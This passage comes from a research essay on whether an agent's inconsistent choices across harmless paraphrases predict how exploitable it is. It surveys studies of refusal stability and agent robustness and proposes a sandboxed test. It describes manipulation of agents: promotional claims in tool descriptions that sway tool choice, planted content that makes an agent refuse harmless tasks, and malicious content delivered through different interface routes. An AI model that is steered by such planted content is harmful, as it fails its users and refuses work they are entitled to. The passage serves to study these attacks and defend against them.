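Variation across paraphrases may still identify the decisions that are easiest to manipulate, because if a choice is close enough for a harmless paraphrase to change it, an attacker can easily change it too. But fairly steady choices may also be vulnerable to stronger manipulation. The promotional claim gave GPT-4.1's edited tool an advantage of about 7.5 to 1. If that corresponds to a shift of 2 in the log odds, it would reduce an 88% preference for the honest tool to 50%. This conversion is rough, because the order of the tools also affected the result.

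### Whether anyone has tested the link

No published study appears to have measured both paraphrase inconsistency and exploitability in the same tool-using agents to test whether the two are linked.

Zhou, Yao and colleagues come closest, in a study of chat models. They report that models with higher unsafe rates also had more mixed refusals, where a model refuses a request in one form and fulfills it in another, but they call this an observation, not a validated finding. The pattern comes mostly from the difference between the two GPT models and the other three. Among those three, DeepSeek-V3 had the highest unsafe rate with the original wording and the fewest mixed refusals. Comparing mixed refusals with the worst-case rate instead would be partly circular, since each mixed refusal also raises the worst-case rate.

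Results from chat may not carry over to agents. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models are easier to shift between refusing and complying when tools are present, even before anyone tells them to use one.

Models that refuse equally often can also differ in how consistently they treat similar prompts. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, tested models on about 10,000 harmless prompts arranged in groups of paraphrases. Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B each refused about 4.7% of them. By the researchers' measure, 41% of Mistral's refusals strongly conflicted with its acceptance of similar prompts, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's. These percentages exaggerate the difference because they count only refusals with conflict scores above a cutoff. The average scores were 0.74 for Mistral and 0.67 for Qwen.

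The Princeton study has some of the necessary data for agents, since it measures both prompt robustness and rule violations for 15 models. One of its four rules for the airline agent is to resist attempts to get around company policy. However, Rabanser and colleagues exclude adversarial attacks, so the violations mostly show how an agent treats ordinary customers. Claude 3 Haiku had perfect prompt robustness in the airline tests but broke the rules often, which is at least a warning against using one score in place of the other.

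*When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) describes how content planted in an agent's environment can make it refuse a harmless task. An attacker who wants to stop refunds, for example, can succeed without making the agent do anything forbidden. A test of the link between sensitivity to wording and exploitability should therefore count induced refusals, which are easy to overlook, as well as harmful actions.

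A test of whether inconsistency predicts exploitability should also cover more than one route of attack, because the link might hold for one route and not for another. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) delivered the same malicious content through two parts of the agent's interface. For 44.9% of model pairs, the model that ranked as more secure on one route ranked as less secure on the other.

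The instructions given to a judge model can also affect the results. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) changed only these instructions, and the measured rate of harmful responses from DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Where possible, testers should use the tool calls and final records to determine whether an attack succeeded.

A tester could check whether inconsistent tool choice predicts exploitable behavior by comparing requests within each agent. They would first measure how much the agent's tool choice varies across harmless paraphrases of each request, then add a misleading tool in a sandbox and record which choices change. If the agent picks the misleading tool on the same requests where its choice varied with wording, inconsistency would be a useful warning of exploitable behavior. Comparing whole agents would give weaker evidence because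 few are available. With 15 agents, a correlation has to exceed about 0.51 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.
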